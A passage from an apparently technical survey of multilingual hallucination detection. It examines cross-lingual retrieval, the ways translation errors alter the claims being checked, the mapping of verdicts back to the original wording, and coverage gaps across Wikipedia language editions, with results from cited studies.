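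Rare names can disappear in any conversion between languages, and people can't see this loss by looking at the numbers in an embedding. *MILCO* (Nguyen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) introduces a retriever that represents text in any language as a list of weighted English words, which people can inspect. For a Chinese question about copying music from the app Momo Live to a phone, the list contained "music", "import" and "phone" but not "Momo". A passage about Apple Music then scored higher than the relevant passage about Momo, 9.89 to 9.64. When the retriever also kept important characters from the original text, the Momo passage scored higher, 13.27 to 11.66.

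That repair worked because the passage was also in Chinese and contained the same character. An English passage would contain "Momo" instead, so the Chinese character would match nothing unless the passage also included the Chinese name.

### Following links between language editions

Most claims are about something with a name, and a detector can use Wikipedia's links between languages to get from that name to the right English article. For the French claim, the detector picks out "phare de Skarn", finds the article in the French Wikipedia, follows its link to the English edition and searches only the English article. It still has to match the French claim to English passages, by translation or embeddings, but it has only a few passages to choose from. Min and colleagues also searched a single article, and found that the choice of retriever made almost no difference in that setting.

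Wikipedia's redirects and links help with the first lookup. Editors aim for one article per concept and redirect other names to it, according to *Mining meaning from Wikipedia* (Medelyan, Milne and colleagues, 2008). The English edition had almost 3 million redirects in 2008, some of them from common misspellings such as "libary". Link text within articles supplies more names and shows how often an ambiguous name refers to each meaning. For example, 84% of links with the text "library" led to the article on libraries and 13% to the one on software libraries. A detector can start with the most common meaning and switch if the rest of the claim fits another one better.

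This route fails if the detector picks the wrong person of the same name, if the native edition has no article on the subject, or if that article has no link to the English one. The lookup in the native edition is especially likely to fail when the edition is small, as the Amharic one is. Even when the detector finds the right English article, the evidence may be in a different one. For example, the cricketer Jack Leach's batting hand appeared only in the England team's article.

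A language model can supply the English title instead. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to suggest titles and alternative names in English and the local language. This doesn't require an article in the local language, but it relies on the model's memory.

### Translation compared with multilingual embeddings

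In 2023, translating questions before searching worked far better than searching with the original questions. AfriQA, released that year, contains questions in ten African languages with answers in English or French Wikipedia. According to Annan and colleagues, direct search with its Twi questions had a recall at 10 of 21.4%. Google Translate raised this to 58.0% and human translation to 66.7%, so machine translation achieved about four-fifths of the improvement from human translation.

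Embedding models have since improved. Annan and colleagues tested several on 1,221 of the Twi questions, using the commercial models as they were in October 2026. They measured nDCG@10, which is 1 / log₂(r + 1) if the right passage's rank r is 10 or less, and 0 otherwise. The right passage scores 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. The table gives averages as percentages.

| Retriever | Twi question | Human English translation |
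|---|---|---|
| MargEmbed-Akan | 71.5 | 84.7 |
| Google's gemini-embedding-001 | 66.6 | 86.9 |
| BGE-M3 (open model) | 58.9 | 84.2 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 53.4 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B (open model) | 51.3 | 82.4 |
| BM25 keyword search | – | 69.2 |

Even the model trained for Twi lost 13 points when the question was in Twi, and OpenAI's model lost 33. Keyword search with a human translation of the question did better than Google's embedding model with the original. However, human translation is the best case for translating questions before searching, and the researchers reported no figure for machine translation. They also searched only 5,357 passages on African topics. All the scores would probably be lower on the full English Wikipedia, which has many more wrong passages to confuse with the right one.

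A model's score in the English column doesn't predict how well it will do in Twi. OpenAI's model was among the best in English, but in a separate test it ranked the correct English translation of a Twi Bible passage first only 25% of the time, against 94% for Google's. Names spelled the same in both languages may have contributed a lot to the OpenAI model's score of 53.4 on the questions.

Park and colleagues did measure machine translation. They took questions from MKQA, a collection of English questions with professional translations, and searched with the multilingual model BGE-M3. They either left each question in its own language or had Qwen3-235B, a large open language model, translate it into English. Recall at 50 rose in all six languages:

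| Language | Original question | Machine translation into English |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| German | 21.6% | 26.4% |
| Japanese | 16.8% | 25.8% |
| Korean | 15.6% | 24.8% |
| Thai | 21.9% | 27.6% |
| Chinese | 16.5% | 26.5% |

The embedding model was the same in both columns, so the gain comes from the language of the query. German gained least, perhaps because it shares an alphabet and many names with English. But the corpus combined English Wikipedia with the edition in the question's language, while nearly all the labelled passages were in English. For an Arabic question, Arabic passages could therefore push the right English one out of the top 50. This can't happen in an all-English corpus, so translation may help less there.

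Nguyen and colleagues searched only English documents, using MKQA questions in 25 other languages without translating them into English. BGE-M3 returned the right document among its first 100 results 75.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for Qwen3-Embed-8B, a model about 14 times as large. BM25 did so 39.9% of the time, presumably by matching names and numbers that look the same in both languages. They did not test translated questions, so these results don't show whether direct search works better than translating the questions first.

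Translation also worked better than the original text when Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *QUST_NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, matched social media posts to fact-checks in other languages. With machine translations in place of the original texts, the share of posts with a correct match in the first ten results rose from 52.9% to 58.5% for one version of multilingual-E5, and from 57.8% to 62.9% for another. Using the original and the translation together gave 46.9% and 58.9%, lower than translation alone in both cases.

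Park and colleagues had more success with a query that combines the English translation, the original question, and the suggested titles and alternative names. It repeats the local parts when the question seems tied to a particular culture. For 1,235 of the 16,828 questions (7%), this query found the right passage when translation alone had not. Half of these passages ranked in the top five. The count doesn't subtract any passages that the plain translation found and the longer query may have lost. The contrast with Liu and colleagues suggests that keeping the name in its original spelling helps, while the rest of the original sentence may add mostly noise.

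Goworek and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion, that good multilingual embeddings gain little from translation. But they translated the documents, which is unnecessary with English Wikipedia, and left the queries in their original languages. They ruled out translating queries because a live search engine may not identify a query's language correctly and has to answer quickly. A hallucination detector usually has more text to identify the language from, and it can often wait for a translation.

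The evidence favours translating the query when searching for English passages. In the test by Park and colleagues, this scored about five points higher for German and nine or ten points higher for Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Running both searches and reranking the combined results may do better than either, but none of these comparisons tested that on English Wikipedia alone.

### When the corpus mixes languages

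A detector can find local facts by searching the Wikipedia in the text's own language as well as the English one. The retriever must then compare passages in different languages, and it may rank passages in one language higher regardless of their content. For example, a German passage that only mentions a town can outrank the English one that gives its founding date. Goworek and colleagues found that multilingual-E5 favoured documents in the query's language almost as strongly as keyword search did, while Nomic's results were spread much more evenly across languages.

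*LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) measures this preference using only the retriever's mistakes. It takes the first 20 results, removes the correct passages in every language, and counts how many of the remaining passages are in each language. If most of these wrong passages are in the query's language, relevance can't explain the imbalance.

Rerankers can also favor certain languages. In tests reported in *All Languages Matter* (2026), about 60% of the documents that one widely used reranker selected were in English or the query's language. This bias should do little harm to a detector that searches only those two languages, but it would do harm if the evidence were in a third language.

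Whether retrievers also favour English for its own sake is less clear, because English Wikipedia simply contains more of the answers. Park and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They used regression to predict each preference score from the size of each edition, the share of right answers it held and several similar factors, then computed

corrected preference = observed score − predicted score + average observed score.

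For Chinese queries, Chinese and English documents had almost equal raw scores, 45.8 and 45.4, but their corrected scores were 50.6 and 38.7. Park and colleagues conclude that retrievers fundamentally prefer the query's own language. Their table supports this only in part. The query's language had the highest corrected score for English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese queries, but English still scored highest for French, Italian and Spanish queries, and Japanese scored highest by a narrow margin for Korean queries.

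This preference is sometimes desirable. *MLAIRE* cites studies in which search engine users preferred results in the language of their query. That reason doesn't apply to a detector, but it may use a retriever built for people.

### Agreement with an English retriever

Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, also report retrieval scores, but they tested retrieval within each language rather than across languages. They machine-translated both the claims from Min and colleagues' biographies and the Wikipedia passages, then searched the Bengali passages, for example, with the Bengali claims. Recall at 5 was 67.7% for English, 63.3% for Arabic and 51.2% for Bengali.

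The researchers took the five passages that the original English retriever had returned for each claim and counted how many the multilingual retriever also returned. They did not check whether the passages contained evidence. Even on English text, the overlap was only 67.7%, so the other languages should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. The overlap was 4 points lower for Arabic and 17 points lower for Bengali.

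Bengali did worse still on the passage that the English retriever had ranked first. The multilingual retriever included that passage among the five it returned for 86% of the English claims and 81% of the Arabic ones, but only 52% of the Bengali ones. The cause could be poor translation, a model with little knowledge of Bengali, or both. The result matters for detectors that translate their reference into the language of the text, because it suggests that a search can work poorly even when the claim and the evidence are in the same language.

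### Misspelled names

Abdallah and El-Beltagy's HalluSearch found no results for the French question, which spelled the town's name "Kaspiisk". The English Wikipedia spells it "Kaspiysk". A basic keyword search treats these as different words, so the query loses its most valuable match. The published log doesn't record why the search returned nothing, though, and the misspelt "vile" or a limit of the search service may also have contributed.

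Translation might not have fixed this query. A translator would probably turn "vile" into "town", but it could easily copy "Kaspiisk" unchanged. Embeddings tolerate misspellings better, because the models break rare words into pieces, and the two spellings may share some of them. The lookup by name succeeds if an editor has created a redirect from the misspelling. Software can also accept article titles that differ by a letter, but it may then confuse two places with similar names.

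Annan and colleagues measured how much such details matter in Twi, whose letters ɛ and ɔ are missing from standard keyboards. In AfriQA's test set, 181 of 486 questions used look-alikes such as the Greek epsilon, which computers treat as different characters. Correcting them raised the score of Google's model from 66.6 to 68.7, while typing plain "e" and "o" throughout lowered it to 62.0. MargEmbed-Akan, which was trained on both kinds of spelling, fell only from 71.5 to 69.5.

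Chatbots make fewer typing errors than people, so a detector can avoid some failed searches by searching with the chatbot's claims instead of the user's question. HalluSearch and ATLANTIS both searched with the question.

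## How translation changes the claim being checked

A mistranslation that barely affects the search can still make the verdict wrong. If "phare" becomes "headlight", the verifier has to decide whether an article about a lighthouse supports a claim about a headlight. Liu and colleagues found that using translated posts improved their search for fact-checks, but when they added machine-translated examples to their training data, the Portuguese result fell by 1.4 points. They suspected that translation had distorted the meaning.

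### Translating the question, the answer and the reference

A detector that works in English may have to translate the user's question, the chatbot's answer or the reference. It usually uses the question only to search for evidence. If the question is mistranslated, the search can miss the evidence, which usually leads to false alarms.

A language model can also fail at this step by answering the question instead of translating it. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) had 13 models translate English questions full of names into Korean, and annotators checked 50 translations from each. Of the 650 outputs, 459 contained errors. In 308 cases, the model did something other than translate, such as answering the question. A detector that searched with such an answer would look for evidence about the model's guess.

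When researchers test chatbots in several languages, translation can also introduce errors before the chatbot answers, because a mistranslated question produces an answer to a different question. For Multi-FAct, Shafayat and colleagues had GPT-4 translate "Write a biography of" into eight languages and asked native speakers to verify the translations. They took each person's name in those languages from Wikipedia's links between language editions or from GPT-4, and native speakers checked a sample of the names.

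An error in translating the answer changes the claim being checked. The verifier may then reject a true claim or accept a false one, even if it has the right evidence and reads it correctly.

An error in the reference can affect every claim that the detector checks against that passage. Errors that alter a fact also seem to do more damage than errors that drop one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested small language models on claims paired with fact-checkers' articles, both intact and damaged. Llama 3.1 8B was 80% accurate with intact English articles. Deleting some of the sentences most similar to the claim lowered its accuracy to 56%, and keeping those sentences but changing details in them lowered it to 22%. Translation errors aren't concentrated in the most relevant sentences as these edits were, so their average harm should be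 much smaller. But a wrong date in the sentence needed to check a claim would have the same effect on that claim.

Some systems translate both the claim and the reference. If "pound" becomes "kilogram" in both, the texts still agree despite the error. But translators sometimes render the same word in different ways. Vu and colleagues reproduce a claim from a Spanish biography, "Ingresó al seminario de Villa Devoto en Buenos Aires", and the Spanish Wikipedia sentence that supports it. Both contain the word "seminario". In the English translations that Vu and colleagues print, the word becomes "seminar" (a class) in the claim and "seminary" (a college for priests) in the Wikipedia sentence, so the two no longer agree.

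### Ambiguous words, names and numbers

Many real examples come from *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), which examines test questions that DeepL, a commercial translation service, translated from English into other European languages. Professional translators marked the errors in 225 of these translations, 25 in each of nine languages. A detector usually translates in the opposite direction, into English, but the same mismatches between languages arise.

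When a word has several senses, another language may use a different word for each. *xTower* (2024) includes the headline "Indian govt withdraws appeal to hug cows on Valentine's Day after criticism". The German machine translation used "Berufung", which is an appeal to a higher court, where a human translator wrote "Aufruf", a public call. A verifier checking the machine translation would find no evidence of a court case. In one question that Thellmann and colleagues examined, the French translation of "wrong" was "faux", which means incorrect, so a question about morality became one about fact.

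Names are difficult to translate because some need a translation while others should keep their sound (*HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, 2025). Vu and colleagues tested how well language models split translated sentences into claims, including a sentence about a footballer who moved to the clubs Olympique Alès and Stade Brestois. They translated it into Arabic, had the models split it, and translated the claims back to check them. The claims from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still had "Brestois", but Gemini's had "Stade Prestois", and those from the older Llama 2 had "Olympique Alice" and "Prestois Stadium". The standard Arabic alphabet has no letter for P, so writers often use the letter for B, and a translator has to guess which one the original had. "Stade" means stadium, but here it is part of a club's name.

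Transliteration can also give two people the same name. The tenth-century ruler and poet Li Yu and the seventeenth-century playwright Li Yu have names written with different characters in Chinese, but in English both are "Li Yu". A true claim about one of the playwright's comedies would seem absurd if checked against the article on the ruler, who died some 600 years before the playwright was born.

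Many of the Korean errors were wrong names too. Annotators found them in 266 of the 650 outputs that *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* examined. One remedy is to look up the established form of each name and give it to the translation model. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), a system from Samsung Research, did this, but the model could still get the name wrong, so the system also had the model review and revise its own translation.

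Many languages allow a sentence without a stated subject. The Spanish claim "Murió de un ataque al corazón" ("died of a heart attack") doesn't show whether the person was a man or a woman. Vu and colleagues print an English translation that begins "He died". The claim is about the gangster Al Capone, so "he" is correct (though the cause of death is not), but it would be wrong for a woman. In Bengali and Swahili, the same pronoun can mean "he" or "she". A translator needs the rest of the text to choose, and a detector that translates one short claim at a time may have discarded it.

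Shafayat and colleagues report that Google Translate did not keep a person's gender consistent even when translating a whole biography, so they used GPT-3.5 instead. Translation can also get gender wrong when the original is clear. In a medical question about a 14-year-old boy with breast growth, DeepL's French translation later called him "cette patiente", a female patient. This error matters because breast growth is a symptom in a boy but would be normal development in a girl.

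Names of institutions and legal terms often have no short equivalent in another language. *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025) describes a claim about bridges built by BRO, India's Border Roads Organisation. The model translated "BRO" into Telugu as "brother". In a law question, the estates of two dead people sued a company, but the Romanian version used "averea", which means a person's wealth and cannot sue.

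Translation can preserve the digits in a date or quantity but change the words around them. DeepL turned a period from 600 to 1450 C.E. into "600 à 1450 avant notre ère", which places it before the common era. In Danish, a plot of 200 acres became one of 200 hectares, about 2.5 times as large. A Romanian translation of an arithmetic problem kept the price of almonds at $10 but changed the unit from a pound to a kilogram. Even a nearly correct conversion can cause trouble. Two miles became three kilometres in Danish, and a verifier with precise evidence might reject the rounded distance because two miles is about 3.2 kilometres. Translating Spanish "billón" as "billion" can also change a quantity, since "billón" means a million million, a thousand times the usual English billion.

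Thellmann and colleagues also estimated how such errors affect language models' answers to the translated questions. After accounting for whether a model could answer the English original, they found that it was 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation had at least one error. Among questions the model could answer in English, the difference was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2, which also marked translation errors, found at least one in 63% of cases. Multiplying 63% by its estimated loss of 6.8 points gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points.

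These figures are correlations, and exam questions differ from factual claims. Still, the figures suggest that most translation errors leave the meaning clear enough to use. The remaining errors still matter for a detector, because one wrong word can change whether a claim is true.

### False claims that become true

Most of these examples would turn a true claim into a false one and cause a false alarm. Translation can also turn a false claim into a true one, which is harder to notice. Suppose the model translating "Le phare de Skarn a ouvert en 1817" has learned from the English article that the lighthouse opened in 1871. If it writes "Skarn Light opened in 1871", the verifier will correctly accept the translated claim, and the detector will miss the hallucination in the French one. A model that has learned more about the subject has more opportunities to make this mistake.

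The evidence that models do this is mostly indirect. *Poly-FEVER* (2025) contains FEVER's English claims in ten more languages. Its creators compared several translators and warned that language models may add invented details to factual claims. They chose Google's service, which followed the original closely without adding information. (DeepL had its own problems: it rendered "The book was read by him" as the equivalent of "Book by him read".)

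*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) examines a related task, in which models turn short database entries into sentences. Some entries are deliberately false. In one version of the test, the researchers told the models to express the claims exactly as given, without correcting them or replacing them with known facts. A detector could give its translator the same instruction. The researchers evidently thought models might silently correct claims, but their task doesn't show how often this happens in translation.

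Ordinary translation software can also fix awkward wording in the source text. DeepL replaced the awkward English phrase "rate of speed" with the normal Danish word for speed. But when another question mistakenly had "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", DeepL kept "plants" in the German translation. A detector needs substantive errors like this one to be preserved, but two examples can't establish a pattern.

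A translation can make a false claim pass the check by making it vaguer. In some of the Arabic tests by Vu and colleagues, "Olympique Alès" was translated as just "Olympique". If a chatbot had wrongly said that the player moved to Olympique Lyonnais, the same omission would have left "He moved to Olympique", which a verifier might accept based on an article about his time at Alès.

People can't catch these changes by reading the translation alone, because fluent wording often hides additions and omissions. *M^2PO* (2025), a method for training translation models, was designed with this problem in mind. A check has to compare the translation with the original. *ORBIT* (2026), a study of fact-checking across languages, gives both texts to two small commercial models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models must accept paraphrase and changes of word order, but reject a translation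 that omits important information, adds unsupported information, changes facts or reverses the meaning. This check could catch "1871" in the Skarn translation without checking the facts about the lighthouse, because it only tests whether the two texts agree.

### Returning the verdict to the original words

A user who reads French wants to know which French words are wrong, and Mu-SHROOM scores systems on the characters they mark in the original text. If the verifier rejects "1817" in an English translation, the software can find the same digits in the French sentence, but most other words are harder to trace.

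One English word may correspond to separate words in the original. In German, "The committee rejected the proposal" is "Der Ausschuss lehnte den Vorschlag ab", where "lehnte" and "ab" together mean "rejected". If the committee actually approved the proposal, the wrong characters are the six in "lehnte" and the two in "ab". Marking everything from "lehnte" to "ab" covers 23 characters and gives an IoU of 8/23 = 0.35. Marking only "lehnte" gives a higher IoU of 6/8 = 0.75, even though it misses "ab".

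Some English words have no counterpart in the translation. For example, the "He" in "He died of a heart attack" does not correspond to any separate Spanish word. Translators also add words to help the reader. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) gives the example "Al's was around the corner", which a language model translated into Italian as "il negozio di Al era dietro l'angolo", adding the word for "shop". The translation was good, but if Al's had been a bar, a verifier would have rejected a claim that was not in the original text, and there would have been no English word to mark as the error.

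Software can try to align the words of the two texts to find words without a match. In the same study, an alignment program that looked for unwarranted additions raised 59 false alarms, only 3 of which were caused by helpful additions of this kind.

Thellmann and colleagues had to transfer marked errors between two translations in the same language, which should be easier than transferring them between languages. They transferred an error only when it was one continuous stretch and the corresponding words appeared exactly once in the other text, and they discarded the rest. A detector has to match claims across languages, and it cannot discard the ones that are hard to match.

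Language models often mark roughly the right stretch of text but get its exact boundaries wrong. In a test on planted translation errors, Mistral-Large had an F1 of 0.34 when its span had to match the official one exactly, and 0.60 when the span could have up to three extra words or pieces of words on either side. These small mistakes lower IoU most when the error is short.

Splitting the answer into claims before translating it avoids some of these problems. Abdallah and El-Beltagy's HalluSearch records the exact words in the answer that each claim came from. A detector could do the same in Spanish, translate the claims afterwards and attach each English verdict to the recorded Spanish words. This would match each verdict to the right claim, but it might not show which words in the claim are wrong.

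If the text is split into claims before it is translated, the splitting has to work in the original language. Vu and colleagues had native speakers examine claims that models had extracted from text in their own languages. GPT-3.5 made 0.25 errors per sentence in Spanish and 0.58 in Bengali. GPT-4 made far fewer, but also did worse in Bengali (0.14) than in Spanish (0.08). A small Gemma model trained for the task made 0.26 in Spanish and 0.22 in Bengali, so the gap is not inevitable. Translating claims separately also removes the surrounding text, which the translator may need to interpret a pronoun or an ambiguous name.

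### The round trip in Multi-FAct

Shafayat and colleagues translated each biography before splitting it into claims. They wanted one score per biography, so they didn't need to trace claims back to the original wording. To test whether translation changed the scores, they took English biographies by ChatGPT whose claims people had already labelled. GPT-4 translated these into eight languages, and GPT-3.5 translated them back into English. The small Mistral-7B then split the text into claims and checked them, with help from Min and colleagues' statistical check. If translation changed no facts, the scores should have matched those for the untranslated text.

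The table compares the detector's scores with the human scores. Correlation measures how closely the two rise and fall together across biographies, with 1 for a perfect match. The last column gives the average human score minus the average detector score, in percentage points.

| Language of the translation | Correlation | Human minus detector |
|---|---|---|
| None (English) | 0.84 | −1.4 |
| German | 0.83 | −0.7 |
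| French | 0.80 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | 0.81 | −1.4 |
| Swahili | 0.81 | −1.5 |
| Arabic | 0.82 | 2.1 |
| Chinese | 0.81 | 4.0 |
| Korean | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| Bengali | 0.84 | 2.7 |

Shafayat and colleagues concluded that translation does not significantly affect the score. This is fair for averages over many biographies, since the correlations barely fell, even for Bengali and Swahili. But the last column shows a modest drop in some languages. The detector's average score was 5.4 points lower than in the English run after translation through Chinese, and 4.1 points lower after translation through Bengali. Such a drop would be expected if translation made some true claims look false.

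The sample was small enough that a moderate drop in correlation could go unnoticed. The English results match those for a set of 44 biographies, and if all the correlations come from that set, the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.66 to 0.89.

Starting in English also made the test easier than the real task, because GPT-4 translated sentences with stated subjects and familiar English names, whereas a chatbot writing in Spanish or Korean may leave the subject out. Translating back into English can also undo an earlier translation error. For example, "Berufung" was the wrong German word for an appeal to hug cows, but it translates back to "appeal", which makes the English sentence correct again. The test would count this as a perfect translation. When a text is originally written in German, an ambiguous word that is mistranslated into English stays wrong.

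Everyone in the sample had an article in the English Wikipedia, and the detector received the right article from the start, so a garbled name could not lead it to the wrong one. This also prevented confusion between people with the same name, such as two playwrights or rulers called Li Yu.

The comparison also used one score per biography, in which false alarms and misses can cancel out. Imagine a biography with 20 claims, 12 of them true and 8 false, and a verifier that never makes a mistake. Translation makes two of the true claims false and two of the false claims true. The verifier still accepts 12 claims, so the score stays at 60%. But 2 of the 8 flags are now false alarms, and the detector misses 2 of the 8 hallucinations:

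- precision = 6 / 8 = 75%
- recall = 6 / 8 = 75%

Without the translation errors, both scores would be 100%. The real scores for individual biographies were also less accurate than the averages suggest. The difference between the human and detector scores had a standard deviation of 13 or 14 points in every language, including English, so errors of ten points or more were common.

Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, found a similar gap between coarse and fine results without translating the answers. On English and Chinese biographies, detectors based on natural language inference matched human judgments well on which sentences contained hallucinations, but poorly on single facts.

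Shafayat and colleagues repeated the round trip using Google Translate instead of GPT-3.5 to translate back into English. Averaged over the eight languages, the detector's scores were 3.8 points below the human scores, compared with 0.4 points below with GPT-3.5. The difference was largest in Spanish and Chinese, where Google's version scored 7 and 6 points lower, but Google did slightly better in German and French. Inconsistent gender may explain part of this, since a verifier may reject a true claim with the wrong pronoun, but the researchers did not measure its effect separately.

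This result seems to conflict with the preference for Google in *Poly-FEVER* because the translated texts were different. A FEVER claim is a single sentence that names its subject, so it has no earlier sentence to be consistent with, and closeness to the original matters most. In a biography, the translation of a pronoun such as "she" also has to match the person named in earlier sentences.

### Biographies labelled by native speakers

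Vu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0 each write 100 biographies directly in each of Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, rather than starting from English. The people described came from different regions and had different levels of fame. The models often declined or wrote something irrelevant, which left 60 to 72 usable biographies per model and language. Two native speakers of each language checked the claims against that language's Wikipedia. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for Spanish and Bengali and 0.73 for Arabic, higher than the 0.68 for FEVER. For a smaller set of 32 people per language, annotators also checked claims against the whole internet.

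The researchers then used Google Translate to translate both the claims and the Wikipedia pages into English, and had four models check the original and translated versions. The table shows accuracy on Gemini's biographies, measured against the labels based on the internet. The number before each arrow is for the original language, and the number after it is for the English translation.

| Verifier | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
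|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.9% → 78.2% | 73.4% → 81.6% | 55.6% → 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% → 81.7% | 79.5% → 82.6% | 65.2% → 79.6% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.0% | 77.9% → 76.3% | 60.6% → 67.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.2% → 84.9% | 85.9% → 84.1% | 86.0% → 84.0% |

Translation helped the two weaker verifiers a great deal in Bengali and somewhat in Arabic, but GPT-4 lost one or two points in every language. It could already read all three, so it probably gained little from English, while the translator's mistakes still hurt its results. On biographies that GPT-4 had written, its accuracy rose by 2.7 points in Spanish but fell by 1.3 in Arabic and 4.5 in Bengali.

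The large gains in Bengali don't show that translation made the verifiers better at catching hallucinations. By the internet labels, 82% of Gemini's Bengali claims were true, so a verifier that accepted every claim would have been 82% accurate, better than GPT-3.5 even with translation. GPT-3.5 accepted 59% of the claims in Bengali and 73% in English, an increase about as large as its gain in accuracy, and it raised fewer false alarms. The evidence is stronger in Arabic, where Mistral's accuracy rose by 8.2 points while the share of claims it accepted rose by only 3.5, so it must also have become better at telling true claims from false ones.

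Much of the benefit of translation may come from better search. Vu and colleagues tested this with Gemini as the verifier and labels based on the native Wikipedia. On Bengali biographies written by Gemini, accuracy was 71.9% without translation, 79.5% when they translated everything before searching, and 70.3% when they searched in Bengali and then translated only the claims and the passages found. On Bengali biographies written by GPT-4, the figures were 70.6%, 70.1% and 65.0%. Translating after the search therefore did not help Gemini judge the Bengali evidence, and may have hurt. In Spanish and Arabic, it made little difference whether they translated before or after searching.

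The models in that study date from early 2024. In 2026, Shah tested two small, slightly newer models and again found that weak verifiers gain most from translation. When GPT-4o-mini translated the claims into English, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 25% to 64% for Greek and from 18% to 51% for Romanian. Qwen 2.5 7B, which did better in the original languages, rose only from 47% to 51% for Greek and from 34% to 43% for Romanian. Llama's accuracy on claims written in English was 80%, and Shah attributes part of the remaining gap to meaning lost in translation. But the English claims were different ones, and some of the gap may exist because they were easier.

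This test also cannot reveal false alarms, because the data contained no true claims. A verdict counted as correct only if the model answered "Refuted", so a model that always gave this answer would have had a perfect score. The German result raises another doubt, because Llama's 70.5% equals 134 of the 190 claims, but only 109 were labelled "Refuted". The percentages are therefore stronger evidence that translation made the models more likely to reject a claim than that it made their verdicts more accurate. Larger models can read the claim and the evidence in their original languages. This avoids translation errors, but the verdict then depends on how well the model knows both languages.

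## What English Wikipedia and other references leave out

A verifier needs a reference that contains the fact, even if it reads both languages perfectly. Suppose French Wikipedia names Anna Reid as the first keeper of Skarn Light and English Wikipedia doesn't mention her. A chatbot that writes "La première gardienne fut Anna Reid" is right, but a detector that searches only English Wikipedia will find nothing about her, however good its translator and retriever are.

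### Coverage limits the search

Coverage is the share of the relevant facts that a reference corpus contains. A verifier can see support for a true claim only if the corpus contains the fact and the retriever finds it, so

share of true claims with evidence = coverage × share of covered facts that the retriever finds.

Take the earlier example of 100 claims, 90 true and 10 false, and a detector that flags everything it finds no support for. If the verifier makes no mistakes, the results depend on coverage and retrieval as follows:

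| Coverage | Covered facts found | True claims with evidence | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 63% | 33 | 23% |
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 27 | 27% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 13 | 43% |

A perfect retriever removes only 6 of the 33 false alarms. A better corpus, searched with the old retriever, removes 20.

Some test datasets don't reveal this limit because their makers write the claims from documents in the collection. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 18,000 claims in English and ten African languages. Annotators wrote each claim while reading a document and skipped documents that lacked information, so a perfect retriever would always find the evidence for a true claim.

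Coverage is easier to judge from how the team built the collection. For claims about culture, they started with Wikipedia articles in each African language and added news reports where those were not enough. For claims about health, they lacked suitable documents in those languages, so they used English articles from the World Health Organization and human translations of them. A detector limited to the native Wikipedia, the edition in the language of the text, would have neither the news reports nor the health articles.

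### Facts missing from the English edition

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *WikiGap* that the English Wikipedia does not contain everything in the smaller editions, though people tend to assume it does because it is so large. They call this assumption "English-as-superset", a term from earlier research. Editors of each edition choose what to include according to their own interests and the media they follow. For example, only the Russian Wikipedia mentioned a connection between Tim Cook, the American chief executive of Apple, and the war between Russia and Ukraine.

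Wang and colleagues built software that adds facts from the French, Russian and Chinese editions of Wikipedia to English articles. In a test, 21 people answered factual questions more accurately and faster with the software than with Wikipedia's ordinary links between editions. The questions were about food, which the researchers chose because editions differ especially widely on it, so the result doesn't show how often a typical claim depends on a fact missing from English Wikipedia.

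*A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects* (2020) cites research that found a strong bias in coverage towards places in the United States and Western Europe. A detector would then raise more false alarms on chatbot text about a town in Ghana than on equally accurate text about a town in Ohio.

Smaller editions also have gaps, some of which reflect editors' views of the subject. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) compares the English and Russian articles on a man named Jones. The Russian article is much shorter and omits many of his career accomplishments, along with two biographies that portray him positively. A detector that used the Russian article would flag true claims about those accomplishments but accept those about his failings.

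### How many facts have evidence in more than one language

*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage on a much larger scale. It grouped the statements in Wikidata, a database of structured facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, into 1.55 billion distinct facts. Software then searched the November 2025 versions of 316 Wikipedia editions for a sentence, table cell or information box that expressed each fact, looking only in the article about the fact's subject.

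The software found evidence in at least one edition for 68% of the facts. Although 61% of the facts were about a subject with articles in at least two editions, the software found evidence in two or more editions for only 32%. Following a link from one edition to another therefore often leads to an article on the same subject that doesn't contain the fact.

Evidence was also concentrated in a few languages. The top five contributed 63% of the pieces of evidence, and the bottom 200 contributed 2.7%. When a subject had an article in a high-resource language, the software found a given fact in it 79% of the time, compared with 36% for articles in low-resource languages.

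Some of this gap comes from the software. Manual checks suggested that it missed 17% of the facts it should have found in the best-resourced languages and 36% in the least-resourced ones, often because an article paraphrased the fact or used an unfamiliar template. If those rates apply to the same groups of languages, the corrected figures are about 95% (0.79 / 0.83) and 56% (0.36 / 0.64), which narrows the gap only from 43 points to 39. These percentages don't translate directly into a detector's error rate, because Wikidata contains many facts that chatbots seldom mention, such as catalogue numbers.

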